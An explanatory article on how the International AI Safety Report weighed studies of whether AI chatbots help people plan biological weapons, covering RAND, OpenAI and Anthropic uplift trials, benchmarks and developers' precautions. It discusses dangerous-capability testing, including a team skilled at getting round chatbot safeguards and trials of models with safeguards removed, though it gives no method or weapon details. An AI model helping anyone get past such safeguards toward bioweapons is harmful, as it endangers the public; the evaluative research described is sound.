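# How the International AI Safety Report weighed the evidence on AI and biological weapons

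## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what does it mean by biological uplift?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review, written for governments, of research on general-purpose AI, which means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. One risk is that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. In some studies of this risk, AI gave people little or no measurable help, and in others it gave them a good deal. A government that uses the report therefore relies on one group's judgement of how those studies fit together, and that judgement depends on the group's rules for weighing evidence and the kinds of study available to it.

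### Who writes it, and who decides

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement issued on the summit's last day, records that the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, says in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the UN's climate panel inspired the report. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but no government has that power over this report.

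Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees from about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, comments on drafts and meets at least twice while each report is in preparation. The Chair must seek consensus among the panel's members but decides if they can't agree. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Those rules covered the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same arrangement for the 2026 Report: the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team, led by the Chair, had full discretion over the content.

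*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 experts who contributed to the first full edition, including the panel; the second had more than 100. Their views differ. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could endanger humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI's powers. The AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts of both editions, and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the second. Some of the firms whose tests were used as evidence could therefore comment on how the writers weighed them, but the firms had no vote on the result.

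The writers synthesise other people's research and run no experiments of their own. The rules forbid them to recommend policy. Because the field moves quickly, the rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided that they are of high quality and the writers acknowledge the sources' limits. This matters a great deal for biology, where much of the evidence is in documents that AI companies release alongside their models.

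There have been five publications so far:

| Publication | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | First version, for the AI Seoul Summit |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | First full edition, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Short supplement on capabilities and risks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Short supplement on risk management and technical safeguards |
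| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Second full edition, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India |

PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the two supplements exist because the field was changing too fast for a single annual report. The 2026 Report dropped subjects such as copyright and environmental impact to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, and it still covers biological weapons. The United States, which had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 Report, commented on drafts of the 2026 Report but did not sign the final version and has not publicly said why.

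### Uplift and its baseline

Information about dangerous biology was in libraries and on the internet long before chatbots, and a model that recites a textbook adds nothing for someone who already has the textbook. Researchers therefore use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with AI than they would have done without it. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study in the 2026 Report as one that compares how people perform a task with access to an AI system against "a relevant baseline", such as internet access without AI. The 2025 Report uses a related but broader term, "marginal risk", for the extra risk that an AI system introduces compared with, for instance, existing technology.

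An invented example shows how much hangs on the baseline. Suppose 1,000 people with internet access attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory task, and another 1,000 attempt it with the internet and a chatbot. In one version of the story, 10 people succeed in the first group and 20 in the second, a rise from 1% to 2%. In another version the numbers are 400 and 800, a rise from 40% to 80%. "AI doubles the success rate" is true of both. But in the first version the chatbot added 10 successes and 980 people still failed, while in the second it added 400 and turned a task that most people failed into one that most people managed. (The smaller rise is not automatically the less worrying one. If the task were a step towards a catastrophe, 10 extra successes could matter enormously, depending on how many people were trying.)

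The choice of baseline can also change the ratio. If the second version had a third group, with books but no internet, and 10% of that group succeeded, the chatbot users' 80% success rate would be an eightfold uplift over the book readers but a twofold uplift over the internet users, even though the chatbot is the same.

Low baselines also make real effects harder to detect. By the usual conventions (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, but only a little over 20 to detect a rise from 40% to 80%. A small study of a very hard task can therefore easily find no statistically significant difference (a null result) even when the AI did help. A null result is weak evidence of no effect unless the study was large enough to detect one.

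Researchers may measure the performance of novices or experts. In the 2025 Report, a novice is typically someone with at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant field, and an expert is someone with a PhD or more. The distinction separates the worry that novices might make weapons they could not otherwise have made from the worry that experts might make known weapons with less effort or design more harmful ones. But Bengio notes that, in the studies under review, some evaluators count any member of the public as a novice, some reserve "expert" for people with decades of specialist experience, and some define neither term, which makes it hard to say how many people a given result applies to.

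### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score the model by itself, are the kind of evidence furthest from a real attack. They are easy to repeat, so they give the best record of change from one model to the next, and researchers can compare a model's score with that of human specialists. By the 2026 Report, leading models matched or beat experts on many of the relevant benchmarks. But a score doesn't show whether a person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or be able to act on a right one. Scores on biology benchmarks can also be too high or too low, for reasons Bengio and colleagues give when discussing tests of hacking skill. A model may have seen the test questions in training, which raises its score, or the testers may fail to draw out everything it can do, which lowers it.

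Ratings of model-written plans come a little closer to measuring uplift, because open-ended writing is a more demanding test than answering set questions. Specialists read plans or laboratory instructions written by a model, often beside ones written by human experts, and judge which are better. But this compares a model with an expert, not similar people with and without AI, so strictly speaking it doesn't measure uplift. The raters also judge only the text. The 2025 Report describes a model whose laboratory instructions raters usually preferred to those written by PhD holders, although the model omitted crucial safety details, such as when to wear protective equipment. It also cautions that a novice with a well-formulated plan may still be unable to carry it out.

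Planning studies are the first kind to compare people with and without AI. One group has an AI system, another has only the internet, and both write plans or answer questions for graders to score. A gap between the groups is uplift in the sense defined above, but only on written tasks. The results also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies that found little or no effect had small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants and models that newer ones soon surpassed.

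In a laboratory study, participants do physical experiments. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn at the bench and not from texts, such as recognising when a procedure is going well and knowing what to try when it isn't. Benchmarks can test how much of this knowledge a model has, and Bengio and colleagues cite one on troubleshooting virology procedures as evidence that AI systems can provide some of it. But only a laboratory study shows whether a person can turn the model's advice into a working experiment. That question is close to the centre of the dispute, and for a long time there was almost no direct evidence on it. When the 2025 Report came out, nobody had published an evaluation of how well novices do laboratory work under a language model's instruction. A year later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had helped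 to fund a study of novices but had not reported results. Laboratory studies also differ from a real attack. Participants work legally, on harmless material, in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped. An attacker would face further stages after the laboratory work, and state weapons programmes with trained staff have failed at those stages.

Evidence can be useful even when it comes from tests that don't closely resemble a real attack. A low score on well-run benchmarks can be fairly reassuring, and it leaves little reason to pay for a laboratory trial of the model. A high score is much less informative, because so many things can go wrong between a correct answer and a successful experiment. As models improved, their benchmark scores stopped being reassuring, but there was not yet any evidence from laboratory trials.

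### Why researchers test harmless stand-ins

Researchers cannot measure how much AI helps people build weapons by giving volunteers a chatbot and asking them to build one. Bengio and colleagues point out that running such a trial, or publishing its results, might break national security laws or breach the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The results could also be an "information hazard", meaning information that does harm when people share it, because a careful account of where AI helps most would be useful to someone trying to build a weapon. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly on state programmes. Bengio lists evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles that stop them among the things that governments and companies keep confidential. Knowing the obstacles matters because help with a step that never held anyone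 back adds little risk.

So researchers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills. The 2026 Report's examples include synthesising a pharmaceutical and growing low-risk bacteria. Results on a proxy task indicate the weapons risk only to the extent that the two tasks are hard for the same reasons. A proxy may overstate the danger if, for instance, a public chatbot answers a harmless question but would refuse the dangerous version. It may also understate the danger, since a volunteer who has only a few weeks is probably less persistent than someone determined to do harm. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. They add that evaluators report results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive.

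### The asterisk and the evidence dilemma

The companies that build the models do much of the testing. The Report marks their work with an asterisk in the reference list and beside each citation. In the 2025 Report, the asterisk goes on anything published by a for-profit AI company, and on preprints where at least half the authors work for such companies. The 2026 Report changes "at least half" to "more than half". The asterisk discloses a study's ties to industry without judging its quality. Developers can test versions of a model with the safeguards switched off, which outsiders seldom can, so some of the most informative studies carry the mark. Developers also have a commercial stake in the results. The asterisk misses some of that influence because it depends only on publisher and author affiliation, so a university team funded by a company would not get one.

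This leaves governments with what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, and bad rules can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, it may arrive after the harm. Biology is a hard case because AI models change faster than the most informative studies can be completed. The text of the 2025 Report was finished on 5 December 2024, and in the weeks before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of anything the report covered. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. He wrote that there was as yet no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

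Both editions discuss a partial solution, which is to agree in advance what evidence should trigger which precaution. Several companies had adopted such policies by 2025. That year, some of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, a much lower standard of evidence than showing that the models give such help.

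## How did the 2025 Report reconcile studies that pointed in different directions?

In the Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), Bengio's team wrote that general-purpose AI for biological uses posed no "clear current threat", though they could not rule out future ones. They had very few studies of uplift, and they called the evidence "mixed". None of it clearly showed that AI would help a malicious actor obtain a pathogen more than the internet would, and no study had tested whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work. In a footnote, they doubted whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk, and they pointed out that it is hard to say when easier access to information becomes dangerous.

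The summary of section 2.1.4 of the January 2025 Report, on biological and chemical attacks, opens with "growing evidence" that AI is lowering some barriers to weapons development for both novices and experts. The word "mixed" is gone, though it would return in the 2026 Report. The summary also says that new language models can produce technical instructions that surpass plans by experts with a PhD, but that their practical use to novices "remains uncertain". Most of the new evidence on chatbots came from one model, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The 2025 Report had to reconcile o1's results with three earlier studies in which AI gave no significant advantage over the internet.

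### Three studies that found no significant gain

The research organisation RAND ran one of the three studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It had 12 teams of three researchers, and each team played a group planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. The paper doesn't name the chatbots, which dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

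Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, met for two days to debate them, and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and operations scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which lowers the combined score of a plan that is decent on one side and hopeless on the other. One chatbot team got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

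Plans from the chatbot teams averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for the internet-only teams. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored 7 or higher, the range the researchers called satisfactory. But the comparison was small, with eight teams against four, and the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. So the trial is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not turn bad plans into workable ones, but it does not rule out smaller improvements.

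The researchers also added three teams with chatbots to one scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all 15. The third team was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. However, only four specialists scored that plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the plan's biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to the chatbot. A team's membership seemed to affect its score more than access to AI did.

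The study's design may have hidden some of what the chatbots could do. One chatbot refused many detailed questions, so its teams fell back on search engines, and the result partly reflects the safeguards of 2023 rather than what the model knew. All the teams also had the same seven weeks, and one told the researchers that its chatbot "just saves time", a benefit that a quality score could easily miss. Bengio also cites a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues as evidence that chatbots help novices develop plans faster than the internet alone would. Both findings can be true, since chatbots can speed up planning without improving the plans.

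OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which the company considered too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explained that the participants worked individually on a single scenario and produced 100 responses for the graders. They had to identify a specific series of steps, and an early omission cancelled the credit for every correct step after it, so someone who made one early mistake could score much like someone who knew nothing. Walsh also thought that both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their conclusions, because participants in both studies had only written plans or found information.

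Critics also objected to OpenAI's statistics. The company had applied a correction that set a stricter threshold for significance, and Walsh notes that the result would have been significant without it. Such corrections guard against false positives, since a researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one even if there are no real effects. But they also make it easier to miss a real effect, which is arguably the worse mistake when the question is whether a product helps people to make weapons. "No significant improvement" is a fair description of both trials in the narrow sense, but the RAND result leaned slightly against the chatbots, while the OpenAI result leaned in GPT-4's favour.

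The remaining source, Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, came out in July 2024, after the Interim Report and only two months before o1. Bengio gives its conclusion, again no significant improvement, but doesn't say how Meta reached it. He gives no sample size for any of the three studies. A minister who relied on the 2025 Report would not learn that RAND's main comparison involved 12 teams, or that OpenAI's result depended on a correction.

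### The o1 results

OpenAI published the more worrying results itself, in the system card for o1, a safety document that accompanied the model. Bengio takes these figures from it:

| Test | Earlier model | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| How often raters preferred the model's plans to those of PhD experts | no figure | 72% |
| How often raters preferred the model's laboratory instructions to those of PhD holders | 55% | 80% |
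| Accuracy in spotting errors in laboratory plans | 57% | 73% |
| Accuracy on questions about the release of a biological weapon | 15% | 80% |

OpenAI concluded that its o1 models could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and it raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium". It did not test whether the models were useful to novices.

The 72% measures how often a model's plan beat an expert's, not whether either plan would work. Suppose that specialists score 100 pairs of plans on RAND's scale, with one plan in each pair by an expert and one by a model. If every expert's plan scores 2, which means it is extremely unlikely to succeed, and the model's plan scores 3 in 72 pairs and 1 in the other 28, the model wins 72% of the time even though nobody has a workable plan. The model also wins 72% of the time if every expert's plan scores 8, which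 means it is likely to succeed, and the model's scores 9 in 72 pairs and 7 in the other 28. In that case everybody has a workable plan, including the experts, who used no AI. The 72% also doesn't show how much better a person would do with the model than with a search engine.

Bengio reports that o1's plans included details that the expert evaluators could not find online, which is at least a comparison with searching the internet. He doesn't say how often this happened or whether the details were correct, and the evaluators would also have failed to find plausible details that the model had made up.

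### How the 2025 Report fits the results together

The 2025 Report accepts each finding as applying to the circumstances in which it was made, and never argues that one set of studies was right and the other wrong. Those circumstances differ in four ways: how old the model was, whether the task was written or physical, whether the user was a novice or an expert, and whether the evidence is public.

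The gap between writing a plan and carrying it out is the best supported of these. Bengio divides weapons development into stages, from planning to release, and considers how AI might help at each. Nearly all his evidence on chatbots is about text. Mouton and colleagues left laboratory work out of their trial and expected it to be harder than planning. But the gap can't explain why o1's results look so different from the earlier ones, because the participants in the RAND and OpenAI trials were working on paper too. It limits what a government can infer about real attacks from both the reassuring and the worrying results.

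The studies do not divide cleanly by participants' expertise. OpenAI's conclusion about o1 concerned experts, but the null results did not come only from novices. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 also included experts, and RAND suggested that each of its main teams have at least one member with biology experience. It is also unclear whether novices or experts would gain more from a model that writes like an expert. Novices might gain more because they have more to learn, or less because they can't tell good advice from bad and will follow both. RAND's two inexperienced teams scored badly even with a chatbot, which is consistent with novices gaining less, but no equally inexperienced team worked without one, so it is impossible to tell whether the chatbot helped them.

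In the summary of section 2.1.4, Bengio writes that AI is lowering some barriers for novices, but shortly afterwards he writes that the practical use of the new models to novices is uncertain. The second statement is better supported, because his evidence on novices consists of the claim about faster planning and a set of results from which OpenAI had excluded novices.

Some of the "growing evidence" about experts concerns scientific models rather than chatbots. The 2025 Report counts some of these models as general-purpose AI, including AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact. It predicted how proteins bind to small molecules with 90% accuracy, compared with 42% for the previous best method, an advance that matters for both medicines and weapons. Bengio considers many such tools too complex for novices, although developers are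 starting to connect some of them to chatbots. RAND and OpenAI tested only chatbots, so their null results do not count against this part of his case.

Secrecy leaves gaps in the published record, and the missing evidence might show the risk to be larger or smaller than the published studies suggest. Bengio reports that a recent language model scored 100% on simulated mass production tasks and 80% on simulated delivery tasks, but he warns that the details of the tests are unavailable, so it is unclear how well they capture the practical difficulties. The 80% appears to be the figure his chart gives for answering questions about release, which sounds much less impressive than succeeding at a simulated delivery. The sceptical evidence is also incomplete. RAND did not name the chatbots it tested, which, as Walsh points out, makes it hard to relate the results to the characteristics of particular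 models.

### Do newer models explain the difference?

The 2025 Report reconciles the studies mainly by the age of the models tested. It gives the three null results, followed immediately by a "however" and o1's 72%. Most readers will infer that AI used to give no advantage over the internet and now does. The Report treats laboratory work the same way, setting a RAND finding of no significant improvement in "lab plans" beside the 80% preference for o1's laboratory instructions.

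These numbers measure different things. The RAND and OpenAI trials compared people with and without AI, while o1's preference scores compared its text with an expert's. The 2025 Report cites no trial that repeated RAND's design with o1. It also doesn't say how often raters would have preferred an older model's plans to an expert's, which is why the table above has an empty cell. The laboratory comparison is weaker still, because RAND's specialists scored whole attack plans that people had written, not laboratory instructions.

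The two kinds of measure can also give different results. According to Bengio, raters already preferred GPT-4's laboratory instructions to those of PhD holders 55% of the time. Yet in its own trial, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave people a mild uplift at most. The tasks differed, and the versions of the model may have differed too. But if a model can write instructions about as good as those of PhD holders and still not help its users much, a rise from 55% to 80% doesn't show how much more help users would get.

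People with access to an AI don't automatically perform as well as its best written answers. The RAND teams' accounts suggest how the benefit might be lost. Several teams spent time trying to get a chatbot to answer and then checking its answers elsewhere, and one thought the chatbot had "maybe slowed us down".

Still, Bengio is probably right that newer models are part of the explanation. Three of the o1 results compare models on what he presents as the same measure, and all three show improvement, one of them by 65 percentage points. A model so much better at finding mistakes and answering questions should be more useful to the person asking, and more accurate answers should need less checking. Mouton and colleagues expected that the risk could change as models improved, and said they had not measured how far the chatbots of 2023 fell short of what an attacker would need. Meta's null result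 fits this explanation less well because it came so soon before o1, but o1 was well ahead of earlier models on tests of scientific reasoning.

Nobody had measured how much had changed for users. Bengio acknowledges part of the difficulty in the caption to his chart, where he explains that researchers had no standard benchmarks, calculated accuracy in inconsistent ways and did not consistently repeat the same tests over time. He also concludes, more carefully than at the top of his summary, that rapid gains on tests make it "increasingly hard to rule out" large-scale risks from models in the near future. The o1 results support that conclusion because they removed a reason for reassurance, but they did not show that novices could now do anything they could not do before.

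### The missing laboratory test and the note on o3

Bengio wrote that the credibility of the risk was a matter of "substantial debate" because nobody had yet published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a chatbot's help. He also wrote that governments would need to take account of classified research on threats.

The late results for o3 added to the uncertainty. In his note on them, Bengio reports that o3 outperformed many human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. The note includes no scores from tests of biological weapons knowledge. Bengio reasons that this advance might bring more evidence of biological risk because earlier advances in science and programming had done so. He adds that the same abilities could help people defend against misuse.

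The note also gives a reason to expect further progress. The o3 results suggested to Bengio that developers could overcome some of their models' limits by using more computing power on each problem. This is expensive, but he took R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down.

OpenAI's o3 announcement made the null results on uplift look even more dated. By the time governments received the 2025 Report, the chatbots RAND had tested were about a year and a half old, and OpenAI had already shown that o3 was stronger than o1, the model with the most worrying chatbot results in the biology section. But the announcement didn't include any measurement of what people could do with o3, and Bengio called evidence on its safety and security implications an urgent priority for the coming weeks and months.

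## What changed in the updates and the 2026 Report?

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 October 2025, was in one respect more cautious about biological weapons than the 2025 Report. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI "could soon assist" people to develop such weapons, whereas the 2025 Report had described AI as already lowering some barriers. They called the evidence "limited and contested". Many studies lacked peer review or independent replication, AI's usefulness varied between stages of weapons development, and researchers still disagreed about whether current systems would be much help to a realistic attacker. Yet the key points at the start of the chapter include the phrase "uplifting both biological and cyber threats", in the present tense, which is a stronger claim than the section itself makes.

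The next supplement, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out on 25 November and was about safeguards. It reported that three leading developers had strengthened the protections on new models because internal tests "could not rule out" that the models could help someone create biological weapons. The First Key Update had already described these decisions.

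The 2026 Report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, gives two verdicts in section 2.1.4. A heading in the middle of the section reads "Relevant capabilities have improved but evidence of real-world uplift is mixed". Near the end, Bengio and colleagues write that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies need to confirm this. The second verdict is noticeably more pessimistic. Neither appears in the executive summary, whose paragraph on biology covers models' knowledge, developers' safeguards and the difficulty of judging how much material barriers still hinder attackers.

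There is no sign of a later update on biology. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November supplement as the second of two.

The most important new evidence between the 2025 and 2026 editions came from a test of virology knowledge and a trial by the AI company Anthropic.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

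The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, explain that the questions often combine text with images and often depend on tacit knowledge. SecureBio tried to write practically relevant questions whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists who answered questions in their own sub-areas, with internet access, scored 22.1% on average.

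Strict marking helps explain the specialists' low score. In the version that Anthropic used, each question has several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get full marks on only about 24% of questions. Somebody who is right 85% of the time would get full marks on about 44%, so a moderate advantage in knowledge can nearly double the score.

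OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. That figure is its ranking against them, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The experts averaged 22.1%, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong. The First Key Update describes the result as "94% of tested subject experts", while the 2026 Report uses "94% of domain experts". The omission of "tested" matters a little, because the result describes the people who took the test and not virologists in general.

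Even so, this was a much harder comparison than most benchmarks offer, because the experts answered questions in their own fields and could look things up. Ho and Berg consider the test substantially more informative about biological risk than the other two benchmarks that developers most often report, one of which they liken to a science quiz. They remain sceptical of inferring uplift from such questions. They distinguish tacit knowledge that someone can put into words, which is the only kind a written test can measure, from "somatic" tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing physical work.

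The test also stopped being useful for reassurance almost immediately. Anthropic had set the experts' score of 22.1% as its threshold of concern for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already exceeded it. The company therefore called the test saturated. Ho and Berg, who use "saturated" for benchmarks on which models approach a perfect score, say models could still score higher on this one.

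### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

The 2026 Report's evidence that AI helps people, rather than just scoring well on its own, comes mainly from a trial in the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic hired participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply people for AI training and testing, and put 8 to 10 in each group. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed and with research tools and extended reasoning available. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

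| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4's lead is probably not due to chance, but it is hard to be sure because Anthropic doesn't explain the ± figures beside the results. If they show the spread among participants, the 38-point gap is about six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). If they are the standard errors of the group averages, the gap is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline by the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

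The size of the uplift is much less certain than its direction. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit for the company to treat it as reassuring. That caution was sensible, because if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been 2.8 times the group's average.

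The upper threshold is odder because, as Ho and Berg point out, five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic had an alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, but if that means 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. Unless the scale runs past 100%, which Anthropic doesn't specify, no model could have reached either figure, so the trial could have been reassuring or inconclusive but could not have found significant additional risk. Ho and Berg also object that readers can't tell where the thresholds came from or what the rubric rewards. Anthropic presumably withholds some of these details to keep dangerous information private, but it is hard to see how publishing the range of possible scores would help an attacker.

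The participants did no laboratory work. Every plan they wrote had at least one flaw that Deloitte counted as a critical failure, which section 2.1.4 does not mention. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than those of the internet-only group.

Bengio and colleagues nevertheless call this a "real-world uplift study", in a sentence that also describes its tasks as proxies. They seem to use "real-world" for any study that tests people and not just a model, since they apply the label to uplift studies in general. But most readers will take "real-world uplift" to mean help with making a weapon, and Anthropic itself calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios". The trial measured how much better people write when they have Claude,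 so it is a planning study, like the RAND and OpenAI trials before it.

In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about uplift, but wondered whether tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many people suppose. The company published this in September 2025, in time for the 2026 Report, but section 2.1.4 doesn't mention it. A pilot with eight people doing easy tasks can't settle much, but it directly tested the step from advice to laboratory work, and leaving it out made the new evidence look more uniform than it was.

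### Do the objections to the older trials apply to the new one?

Bengio and colleagues discount the older studies because of their small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants and outdated models. They take these objections from Peppin and colleagues' *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025). They do not raise any of them against Anthropic's trial by name, although they later call for larger studies and so concede the objection about sample size.

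A study as small as Anthropic's can easily miss a real benefit, but it is unlikely to produce a 38-point gap by luck. When a small study does find a benefit, its estimate of the size is unreliable and usually too high, because such studies tend to reach significance only when chance has widened the gap. It is therefore reasonable to give the new trial more weight on whether AI helps with planning, but not to rely on the figure of "2.53 times".

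The complaint about participants applies at least as strongly. Anthropic calls them novices but doesn't give their qualifications or their experience with chatbots. People who find work through AI staffing firms may be unusually good at getting useful answers from a model, which would inflate the uplift. They may also care less about the result than a determined attacker would, and two days is a short time. The published account doesn't show which of these matters more.

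The new trial has the clear advantage of being more recent. If models keep improving, an old null result may no longer hold, and an old positive result probably understates what newer models can do. The system card supports this argument better than anything in section 2.1.4. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had given an uplift of 1.53 times in an earlier round, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The 2025 Report had lacked uplift figures for different models on much the same task. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. Since Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out together, uplift seems to depend on how capable a model is, not simply how new it is.

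The trials differed in safeguards as well as age. At least one of RAND's chatbots refused many questions, while Anthropic's participants used a model that had no safeguards. Removing the refusals may therefore explain some of the contrast between "no significant improvement" and "substantial assistance". Testing a model without safeguards is a good way to find out what it could do for someone who gets past them, but it shows less about the product that the public uses.

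Some objections from the First Key Update also apply here, since no one had independently replicated the trial and its grading rubric is secret. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for such trials at seven leading companies. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic with one, evidently leaving aside the trials that OpenAI and Meta had published in 2024. Bengio and colleagues refer to "controlled studies" in the plural, but they describe only one with a clearly positive result, and the company that makes the model ran it.

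### What "could not rule out" means

All three companies acted under their own safety policies, but their decisions in 2025 were not identical.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon of mass destruction. Some tests are meant to show that a model is safely below the threshold ("rule-out") and others that it is above it ("rule-in"). Anthropic concentrated on ruling out for Opus 4, and the results were inconsistent. The model beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. On two long virology tasks, with five attempts allowed, it scored 83% and 72%, where less than 50% would have been reassuring and more than 80% would have counted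 as ruling in. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but its critical errors would still have stopped many would-be attackers. Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly place the model below the threshold, and released it with stronger security against theft and filters that block a narrow class of dangerous biological information.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as having "High capability", a category for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It called this precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind had a slightly different reason. According to the First Key Update, it decided that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to count as an early warning sign. That is a finding about the model, but it doesn't show that the model helps anyone. A month later,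 the Second Key Update grouped all three decisions under "could not rule out".

The phrase describes what a developer didn't know, which depends on its tests as well as its model. The less thoroughly a company tests, the less it can rule out. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Uncertainty about those models was, if anything, greater, but it didn't lead the companies to announce precautions that Bengio and colleagues could cite.

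The decisions are still some evidence of risk. Safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so a company has reasons to play down the risks of its own models, and one that adds protections anyway probably takes the danger seriously. Ho and Berg sensibly concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified because the tests couldn't rule it out either.

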